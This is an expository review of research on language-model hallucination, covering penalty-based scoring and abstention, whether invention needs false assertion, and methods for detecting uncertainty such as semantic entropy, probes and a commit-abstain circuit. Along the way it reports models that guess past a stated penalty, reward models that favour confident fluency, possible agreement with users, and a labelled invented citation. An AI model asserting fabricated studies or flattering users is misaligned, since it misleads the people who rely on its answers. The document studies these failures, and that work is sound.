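The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule, a setup they call a closed rubric, and scored the same answers under each penalty. They then repeated the test with the rule stated, at thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each table cell gives the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

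| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Closed, L = 3 | Closed, L = 9 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | −0.1 → 0.3 | −1.8 → −0.2 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | −0.8 → 0.0 | −3.5 → −0.8 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | −0.9 → −0.1 | −3.7 → −1.0 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
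| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.5 → −0.3 | −2.3 → −1.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The closed-rubric scores for penalties 3 and 9 follow from the first two columns. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 71% of questions and scored 0.43 at a penalty of 1, so it was wrong on 28%. At a penalty of 3 it would score 0.71 − 3 × 0.28, or about −0.1.

The first column shows the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With open rubrics, the safeguard raised the score of all four models at every penalty.

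However, the gain at a penalty of zero comes from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. This supports their claim that one system can do well under every rule if it is told the rule, but a system that abstains still loses accuracy.

The table also shows that, at a penalty of 1, all four models did better with the safeguard even under the closed rubric, which does not state the penalty. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar result for a method that lets a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abstain. The method scored slightly worse than the baseline with no penalty (13.98 against 14.31) but better with a penalty of 1 (−0.78 against −1.38).

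### Do models adjust to a stated penalty?

The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, even though it was told to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

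Other tests have found a weaker response. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several of them. In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues found that abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. They got better scores by asking models for their confidence and applying the threshold afterwards, so the models could report useful information about their uncertainty but did not act on it. In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues found models much more sensitive to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, though the two can create identical incentives. In another test, models chose better when they faced the decision separately, or when they answered first, then estimated their confidence, then calculated the expected score.

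Stating a penalty therefore does not reliably make a model behave in the way that would maximise its score. Kalai and colleagues could reply that developers have had little reason to train models to do this, and that open-rubric benchmarks would give them one. But early attempts to train models to follow a threshold in the prompt have had weak results.

### Would new scoring change the models or only rank them differently?

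Rescoring existing answers moves GPT-5-mini above o4-mini but does not change how either model answers. The proposal depends on developers caring about the new ranking and training or selecting their models accordingly. Kalai and colleagues trained no model in their experiment, so it shows which systems a scoring rule would favour but not how developers would respond. OpenAI's summary of the preprint also says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

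OpenAI and Anthropic have evidently accepted some loss of accuracy in return for fewer errors, even while most of the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when no penalty for errors was mentioned, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. Binary grading may slow this shift, but it has not prevented it.

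*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) is a rebuttal of this diagnosis. It argues that hallucination is a structural property of the transformer architecture, and that incentives affect only how it appears on the surface. As evidence, it cites an earlier experiment in which hallucination persisted after the researchers removed the incentives, and stopped only when they added an external system to control what the model could assert.

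Like the rebuttal, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate even if nothing rewards guessing, though their reasons are statistical. In a talk published in December 2025, Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring the errors down to zero, and the rebuttal disagrees. Even if the rebuttal is right about the architecture, better scoring could still reduce hallucination in the finished product, because a benchmark that penalises errors would reward a developer for adding an external checker just as much as for training the model to abstain.

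Some scoreboards have begun to change. Anthropic reports a net score for its models, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis has gone further by including AA-Omniscience in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the test is one of nine in version 4.1 of the index and contributes separate scores for accuracy and for avoiding hallucination. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since the index is a headline measure. But the nine also include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the binary tests in their survey.

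### Who chooses the penalty?

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm the error would do. Expanding an abbreviation wrongly does little harm, but giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift is dangerous. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any penalty above zero.

For benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues suggest testing at several confidence thresholds. They accept that the values may be somewhat arbitrary or even random, because a model can adapt to a threshold it is given. This works less well outside a test. Users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges, so the developer still has to choose a default. A model could do well at every stated threshold and still guess too readily when a user asks a question without giving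 one. Closed rubrics with penalties suited to each question could test whether a model adjusts to the stakes without being told them, but testers would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

Developers may also have commercial reasons to set the default low. In the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing accepts the mathematics but argues that the remedy would spoil the product. Xing thinks that users want a confident answer to any question, and that assessing uncertainty would still take relatively expensive computing even if chips and energy became cheaper.

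In the *Nature* experiment, the safeguard required two answers and a judgement instead of one answer, and it reduced the share of questions that GPT-5 answered from about 93% to 56%. The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use, since few people ask questions as obscure as SimpleQA's. Users might also accept more abstention where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine or law.

Training can also make a model favor confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate responses during post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and it picks up the same preference. The language model can then get a higher score by sounding sure, whether or not it is right. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this incentive unless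 developers also changed what they ask raters to reward.

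## The argument that new theories need invention, and the reply that a guess need not be asserted

With better benchmarks and instructions for raters, a model might learn to state fewer things it cannot support. Some people fear this would make the model less useful to science, because a new theory is unsupported when someone first thinks of it.

### From new theories to hallucination

The argument has two premises, 1 and 3, and each leads to the step after it:

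1. A new theory claims more than the existing evidence supports.
2. So someone, or some system, must first produce it without that support.
3. A system that never hallucinates produces only what its evidence supports.
4. So a system that never hallucinates cannot produce a new theory.

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) defended premise 1 with an argument from David Hume. No valid argument leads from observed cases to unobserved ones. A law of nature covers both, so nobody can deduce it from observations. Popper concluded that scientific theories are inventions, "conjectures boldly put forward for trial", which scientists give up if observations contradict them.

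He also denied that anyone can observe first and theorise later. He once began a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe.

Popper had no doubt that someone could build a machine that found regularities in, say, sequences of coloured counters. But its makers would have to decide beforehand what counted as similar and what kinds of law it could find. Part of the invention would be theirs, so the machine would not have learned laws from data alone and would not refute his view that new theories need invention. The designers of a language model specify far less, though they still choose its architecture and what it learns to predict.

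The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already called the step from evidence to a new hypothesis "abduction". In lectures at Harvard in 1903, he described how it works. Someone notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. For example, a street-cleaning lorry would explain a wet street on a dry morning, but so would a burst pipe. Abduction therefore gives a reason to investigate whether a lorry wet the street, but not yet a reason to believe it did.

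Premise 1 is too strong if it means that every new theory starts with no support. Einstein's theory of gravitation explained an old anomaly in Mercury's orbit as soon as he published it, and a new mathematical theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. But the argument requires only the weaker claim, which is hard to dispute, that many theories have too little support at first for anyone to state them as true.

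### Who applies the argument to AI

The creativity researcher Oliver Bown writes in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called hallucinations a good thing because GPT's strength lies in its creativity.

Several scientists express a similar view in William Broad's *New York Times* article *How Hallucinatory A.I. Helps Science Dream Up Big Breakthroughs* (2024). Amy McGovern, who directs a US federal AI institute, told Broad that hallucinations give scientists "the chance to explore ideas they might not have thought about otherwise". James Collins of MIT, who is looking for new antibiotics, asks models for completely new molecules. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind recalled a move by the company's Go program in its 2016 match against a champion. His colleagues first thought the move was a mistake, but it was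 the turning point of the game.

These examples support step 2, since each involves an idea that nobody had yet tested. They give little support to premise 3, because none of them is a false statement. Listing a molecule as a candidate does not assert that it kills bacteria, and a move in Go is not a statement. Broad reports that some of the scientists avoid the word "hallucination" for this reason and compare the outputs to conjectures. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, whose team used AI to design a catheter that keeps bacteria out, dislikes the word and stresses that such designs need testing.

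In the main example of *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction* (Galitsky, 2026), an engineer asks a language model whether a chemical reactor packed with solid catalyst could keep its temperature steady without external control. The model's answer is that an "internal oscillatory catalytic feedback mechanism" would do this, with hot spots moving along the catalyst. Nothing in reactor engineering supports such a mechanism.

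The engineer treats the model's answer as a suggestion and asks whether any variation along the reactor could damp the temperature swings. The laws of physics and the safety limits rule out the model's mechanism but allow a different design, in which the catalyst's strength varies along the reactor and metal-like inserts conduct the heat away.

Galitsky turns this into a formal problem with four parts:

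- T is the background theory, such as the physics of reactors.
- A is the set of hypotheses that a solver may assume.
- O is the observation or goal to explain, here a steady temperature.
- IC is a set of constraints that no answer may break.

An explanation is a set of hypotheses H, drawn from A. T and H together must imply O, H must be consistent with T and IC, and no simpler or lower-penalty set may meet both of these conditions. To count as an invention, H must also differ from known standard designs. The model's hallucination enters A as a hypothesis with a low prior probability. The solver then tests it, so hallucinations are "neither trusted nor suppressed", in Galitsky's words.

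The reactor example supports the value of hallucination less than it appears to. The set A contains the varied catalyst, the heat-conducting inserts, two conventional methods and the hallucinated feedback mechanism. The solver rejects the feedback mechanism and accepts the catalyst with the inserts, and it would find the same answer if the hallucination were deleted from A. The hallucination could have helped only earlier, by leading the engineer to think about variation along the reactor, and a model that offered the mechanism as speculation could have done that too.

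Galitsky also tested the method on 30 questions designed to draw plausible but false explanations from a model. Of the answers that contained hallucinations, 6% led to a feasible and non-trivial invention without further processing. This rose to 16% with a filter that removed whatever broke the constraints, and to 39% with the full method. Galitsky describes the last step as nearly a fourfold gain, but 39% is about two and a half times 16%. The sample is small, and the experiment did not test a model that labelled its ideas as guesses. The results therefore suggest that careful reasoning can recover something useful from a false answer, but not that an inventor needs the false answer.

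### Proposing without asserting

Galitsky's method begins with a person treating the model's output as a hypothesis instead of a fact. The main reply to the argument is that the model could do this itself. Science does need unsupported ideas, so steps 1 and 2 hold, but step 3 is false. To avoid hallucinating, a system has to stop asserting ideas it cannot support, but it can still offer them as conjectures.

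Hallucination is usually defined as unsupported output, which includes conjectures even when they are presented as guesses. Such guesses should be exempt, as fiction written on request is.

Many philosophers understand assertion as a commitment. A person who asserts something vouches for its truth, owes reasons to anyone who asks, and should withdraw the statement if it proves false. In the same 1903 lectures, Peirce compared asserting to betting, because both expose a person to bad consequences if the statement is untrue. Someone who conjectures commits to much less, roughly that the idea is possible and worth testing.

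The difference also shows up in numbers. Suppose that a hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, a test of it costs $10,000, and a confirmed result would be worth $10 million. The expected gain from testing it is

0.01 × $10,000,000 − $10,000 = $90,000

Now suppose a model states the hypothesis as fact on a benchmark that awards 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 3 for an error. Its expected score is 0.01 − 0.99 × 3 = −2.96. Asserting the hypothesis makes sense only if its probability is above 75%, but testing it makes sense above 0.1%.

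Scientists can take a theory seriously without asserting it, as Popper and his fellow students in Vienna did in 1919. They were thrilled when Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations confirmed Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars. But Popper recalled that few of them would have said they believed the theory was true.

Bown makes the same objection to Altman, arguing that we can let our imaginations run freely "without mistaking our imagination for fact". Bown says creative work combines generating ideas with evaluating them, and people often separate the two on purpose. When people brainstorm, they aim for quantity and delay judgement. They may suspend disbelief for a while, but nobody has to present the ideas as true.

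Popper thought scientists need some dogmatism, because if they give up too easily they may never find out that an idea was nearly right. Likewise, a model that dropped each conjecture at the first doubt would be bad at developing theories. But a researcher can work on an idea for years while telling everyone that it is unproven, so persistence does not require false assertion either.

### One idea stated in two ways

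Consider an invented example. A researcher asks a model why some people develop disease D, and the model's answer involves gene G. In one version, the model writes:

> I know of no study that links G to D. But G helps cells clear away a protein that builds up in D, so some variants of G might raise the risk. You could test this by comparing how common those variants are in people with and without the disease.

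In the other version, it writes:

> Variants of G double the risk of D, as a 2019 study of 4,200 patients found.

The study does not exist.

Both answers contain the same new idea, that variants of G raise the risk of D. The second adds only a figure and a study, which contribute nothing to the theory. If researchers later find that the variants do raise the risk, the first answer was a good guess, but the second is still a fabrication because nobody carried out the study it describes. If the idea turns out to be wrong, the researcher who read the first answer has wasted a test that she chose to run, while the researcher who read the second may have built on a result that never existed.

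The invented study could even hold back discovery. A researcher who thinks someone has already examined 4,200 patients has less reason to run the test herself, so a true idea might go unconfirmed for longer. She can look for the study and find that it does not exist, but she would learn nothing about the disease from that search.

Labelling the idea as a guess does not remove every risk, because the first answer also contains assertions, such as the claim that G helps cells clear away a certain protein. If the model made that up, the hypothesis loses its rationale, even though it was worded with "might". A model that gets its background facts right should therefore produce better conjectures.

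Suggestions can also contain assertions that are easy to overlook. Bown describes a supermarket's app that invented recipes from the ingredients in a customer's basket. One of them, an "aromatic water mix", would have produced chlorine gas. A recipe is a proposal, and this one was original, but the app also called it the perfect drink to quench a thirst. People also reasonably assume that a recipe is safe to follow. Describing it as a new idea that nobody had tried would have been true, but not nearly enough of a warning.

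### Does a model assert anything?

The reply assumes that a language model can both assert and conjecture. Some philosophers doubt that it can assert at all. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. Bown suggests that it might be better to call everything GPT produces a hallucination, because the model never checks any of it against the world.

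Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that a trustworthy informant has to present what they believe to be true. A creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job gives her pupils accurate information, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. In Pritchard's view, a language model cannot meet this condition even in principle, because it does not understand its output and so, like a thermometer and unlike a liar, has no beliefs about it.

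Pritchard's second argument, which does not depend on belief, is that language models are usually right without being "safe". He calls a source safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but does not know it, because the draw could easily have gone differently. They would know if they read the result in a respected newspaper. Trusting a language model is therefore not a way to gain knowledge, although a person can gain knowledge by using one and checking what it produces.

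Pritchard points out that models usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it, whereas a liar would be likely to defend it, and takes this as evidence that models are indifferent to truth. The evidence is weak, since a model that tends to agree with its users might withdraw a true statement just as readily. Models also have some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, since the confidence they reported in the RiskEval test was useful. Pritchard limits the claim to current generative AI and accepts that later systems might be different.

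Even if models have no beliefs, conjectures and assertions are still worded differently, and people use them differently. A reader takes "a 2019 study found" as a report of something that happened, and may act on it.

Indifference to truth also does much less harm to a conjecture than to an assertion, because nobody has to trust the source of a hypothesis to test it. But the source still affects the cost of finding a correct one. If each test costs $10,000, researchers spend about $1 million per success when one guess in a hundred is right, and about $1 billion when one in 100,000 is. Bown similarly says that a creative search can be blind without being random. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucinations, is more sceptical about relying on accidents. It argues that until people understand how such output arises, the hoped-for creativity remains "unintended and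 uncontrolled divergence".

### When hallucination threatens science

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) asks how scientists can draw reliable conclusions from models that hallucinate. He doubts that better training can eliminate hallucination in models that generate complex data, because the training data cover so little of what such a model could produce. For instance, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

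Rathkopf counts an output as a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

- It misrepresents the thing under study, according to the standard interpretation of outputs of that kind.
- The misrepresentation is unintended, unlike the deliberate simplifications in many scientific models.
- The model produced it, instead of copying an error from its training data or from the user's input.

The first condition makes the reply more exact, because under it an output's status depends on what people take the output to represent. Rathkopf's example is SEEDS, a model that takes a few conventional weather forecasts and generates a large set of new ones, typically 512. Meteorologists read each new forecast as one way the weather might turn out, so a forecast of rain on a day that stays dry is not a hallucination. But a forecast with a physically impossible combination of temperatures and pressures is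 a hallucination, because it presents an impossible state as possible. By the same reasoning, a conjecture about gene G can be false without being a hallucination.

The developers of SEEDS could not rule out that some of its forecasts are physically impossible. Rathkopf argues that scientists can still rely on the whole set, provided such forecasts are not too common and do not all err in the same direction. The developers also checked the resulting probabilities against past weather.

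AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, needs different safeguards. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and the model may invent a neat, compact one for them. DeepMind reduced this by adding training examples that show these stretches as loose loops. AlphaFold 3 also generates many candidate structures and ranks them using a component trained to predict errors and rules from chemistry, such as a penalty for overlapping atoms. It then gives each part of the chosen structure a confidence score so that scientists can see which parts to doubt.

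Rathkopf concludes that we should judge the whole workflow, because it can be reliable even if the model at its centre still hallucinates. This also weakens the argument from theory formation, because a system can generate unsupported candidates internally and release only those that pass its checks. Such a system produces new ideas without asserting anything unsupported or showing the user its bad guesses.

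The choice of filter matters, though. Sumukh Aithal and colleagues define hallucinations in image-generating models as outputs that are very unlikely given the data, and their filter removed 95% of them in tests on artificial data. Rathkopf objects that an output unlike anything in the training data may be an error or a discovery, and that this filter would discard both. Trying to eliminate hallucination by keeping a model close to its training data would therefore run into the problem the argument describes. Rathkopf would instead check outputs against what scientists know about the subject being modelled, such as the physics of the atmosphere.

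Rathkopf accepts that this remedy, a reliable workflow, may be impossible in fields without mature knowledge of the subject. People most want new theories in those fields, and scientists there can still test conjectures by experiment, but they have little to help them choose which ones to test. Rathkopf also rejects the argument that AI's reliability does not matter because it only supplies hypotheses, since researchers decide which ideas to pursue partly by how reliable the source seems.

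### What the reply requires of a language model

The reply works in practice only if a language model can mark its guesses accurately. A model that began every sentence with "possibly" would never assert a falsehood, but its readers wouldn't know which sentences to check. The marked statements have to be wrong more often than the unmarked ones, and the marking has to cover the details as well as the main idea. In the gene example, "might" applies to the hypothesis but doesn't warn readers that the claim about G earlier in the same sentence could be invented. Current models have trouble even with the simpler task of abstaining, and often answer when a stated penalty should have stopped them.

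Training against false assertions must also preserve the model's ability to guess, which depends partly on the grader. A grader that checked every sentence for a source would mark the link between G and D as unsupported in both versions of the answer, and training on its scores would discourage both. If it penalised only unsupported claims that the model presents as fact, it would penalise the invented study but not the hypothesis.

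Even a careful grader might not be enough, because the same network produces both assertions and guesses. Training that makes an unsupported claim less probable after "studies show that" could also make it less probable after "one possibility is that". The Communications of the ACM column *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity* suggests, without testing the idea, that a model with no hallucinations could still be creative, but its output would be predictable. Such a model could propose hypotheses about disease D, though perhaps mostly ones the researcher had already considered.

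## Whether a model can tell when it does not know

A model can say "I don't know" in place of a wrong answer only if some signal distinguishes its wrong answers from its correct ones before the user sees them. Researchers have looked for this signal in the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the confidence it states, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, and patterns of activity inside the network.

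Researchers usually score a confidence signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Calibration alone does not ensure a good score. A calibrated model with 60% confidence in every answer scores 0.5, while a calibrated model with 80% confidence in half its answers and 40% in the other half scores 0.71.

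### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The easiest signal to compute is the probability the model gave to the words it produced, but this probability is spread over different wordings as well as different facts. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability between them, so each can have a low probability even when every likely answer names the same city. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used the spread of these probabilities to predict errors and got an average AUROC of 0.691.

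A tester can also ask the model whether a proposed answer to a question is true, and measure the probability that its next word would be "True". This method, called P(True), scored 0.698 in the same experiments and seemed to improve with model size.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage gives mixed results. The confidence that models reported in the RiskEval test was useful, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either carried no information about whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the number mainly indicated which model had produced it. The task, judging the age of an answer's author, was unusual, and stated confidence may be more informative on factual recall.

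### What post-training does to calibration

GPT-4, released in 2023, lost some of its calibration during reinforcement learning, and later work mostly finds the same pattern. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute the damage to learning from rewards, which makes models overconfident because overconfidence earns reward, whereas learning to imitate example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence.

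The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes much of this to how models judge their own answers. They are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it.

Developers can partly repair calibration without retraining the model by fitting a curve that converts its raw scores into observed rates of success. But the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same, and improving the order requires a better signal. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared two filters on Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model with 14 billion parameters. One used recalibrated P(True) scores, and the other used recalibrated scores from a version of the model that they had trained to judge answers.

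On trivia questions, the P(True) filter let through 20.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The trained judge let through 30.9%, and 14.5% were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the judge let through about 264 right answers, compared with 156 for the filter, and almost the same number of wrong ones (45 compared with 46). On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the judge still scored worse than a system that always abstained.

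### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' own method avoids the problem of wording by comparing meanings. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose ten answers about an obscure person's birthday give "3 July" four times, "15 June" twice and four other dates once each. The first group contributes −0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.37, the second 0.32, and the four single answers 0.92 together, for a total of 1.61. The highest possible value for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.70.

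| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, in ten different wordings | 0 | Yes |
| When is this obscure person's birthday? | Six different dates | 1.61 | At most one date is |
| Where was Barack Obama born? | Chicago, ten times | 0 | No, he was born in Honolulu |

The first row shows the advantage over comparing exact wordings, which would give the maximum of 2.30. The last row shows that semantic entropy cannot distinguish a model that makes the same error every time from one that is right every time, and taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not help. As *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, the score depends only on the model's distribution of outputs, which contains no separate record of the truth.

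Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors, meaning errors that change from one random draw to the next. They call these "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that persist under rephrasing.

Averaged over five sets of questions and six models from 2023, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer looked more certain than a randomly chosen right one about one time in five. Some failures came from the grouping step. When Llama 2 dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different answers, so it flagged a correct reply.

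Semantic entropy does much worse at recognising questions that have no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for ten models that average about 0.53, barely above chance. A model can give the same unsupported answer each time, so agreement between samples is weak evidence that a question has an answer.

### Probes on the network's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers, with weights learned from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

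Probes look almost perfect under favourable conditions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 for probes on a single middle layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Detectors based on repeated sampling reached at most 0.541 on the same material. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe, and that more complicated classifiers added little.

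Both results come from testing a probe on new questions from the datasets it was trained on. Srey and colleagues found that scores dropped clearly when they moved a probe to another dataset, and dropped more when the type of task also changed, for instance from open questions to multiple choice. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found close to random performance outside the training data, even between similar question-answering tasks. A probe can apparently score well by learning what errors look like in one dataset.

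*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others, except when the two tasks relied on overlapping parts of the hidden state. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on statements that flattered the user or came from a model told to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, but a developer would still have to anticipate which kinds will matter.

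Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so a change of subject affects it less. But it takes a lot of computation, because the model has to answer each question many times. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computation by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. The probe should therefore also have trouble with errors that the model repeats across its answers.

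Long answers are harder for both methods because one paragraph can mix true and false claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and checked whether these agreed with the claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

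Srey and colleagues applied probes trained on short questions to claims in long texts about 500 people, places, works and events. The probes could still separate true claims from false ones to a modest degree, about as well overall as methods that sample five answers. On some subjects, their performance was close to chance.

### Familiar names

A high probe score does not show that the model uses the information when it decides whether to answer. Researchers test this by changing the internal state and checking whether the decision changes.

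*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Google's Gemma 2 models were asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

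Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also large, about twice the size of the hidden state.

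Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in 2025 in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and "known answer" features suppress them if the question concerns something familiar. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and says it has no definitive record of him.

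When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

This mechanism explains one kind of invented citation. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, even though the model did not have the answer. Suppressing those features enough made the model decline to answer. The mechanism therefore seems to respond to whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the particular fact.

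These are case studies of a few prompts, without a measured success rate. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger test on ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They used answerable questions alongside questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Before the model produced its first word, they compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

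The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. Even so, it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each component of the network. They trained the gates to favour answering when a question was answerable and abstaining when it was not. In one run, the training also pushed all the gates open, and in another it pushed them closed. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network. Those that promote abstention tend to come later, and their effect is often too weak to reverse the decision.

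Strengthening each group up to threefold gave these results:

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen answer-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Strengthen abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each intervention reduces one type of error but increases the other, much as changing a confidence threshold would. Even a thousandfold increase in the components that promote abstention did not eliminate unsupported answers.

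Removing components had less consistent effects. Removing the abstention-promoting group switched 17.1% of cases from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. Removing the answer-promoting group unexpectedly also increased answering, switching 31.7% of cases to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining. It also lowered the average AUROC by 0.17, so these components evidently help to distinguish the two kinds of question as well as promote answers.

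A small classifier that used the activity of the circuit's components made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models themselves. It declined only 12.7% of answerable questions, and it also beat the models on two datasets it was not trained on. The models therefore contain information about what they cannot answer that they do not fully use in their decisions, and training could draw on it. However, the study covers only questions that lack an answer or the necessary context, not those that have an answer the model gets wrong, such as a person's birthday.

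### Guesses and learned falsehoods

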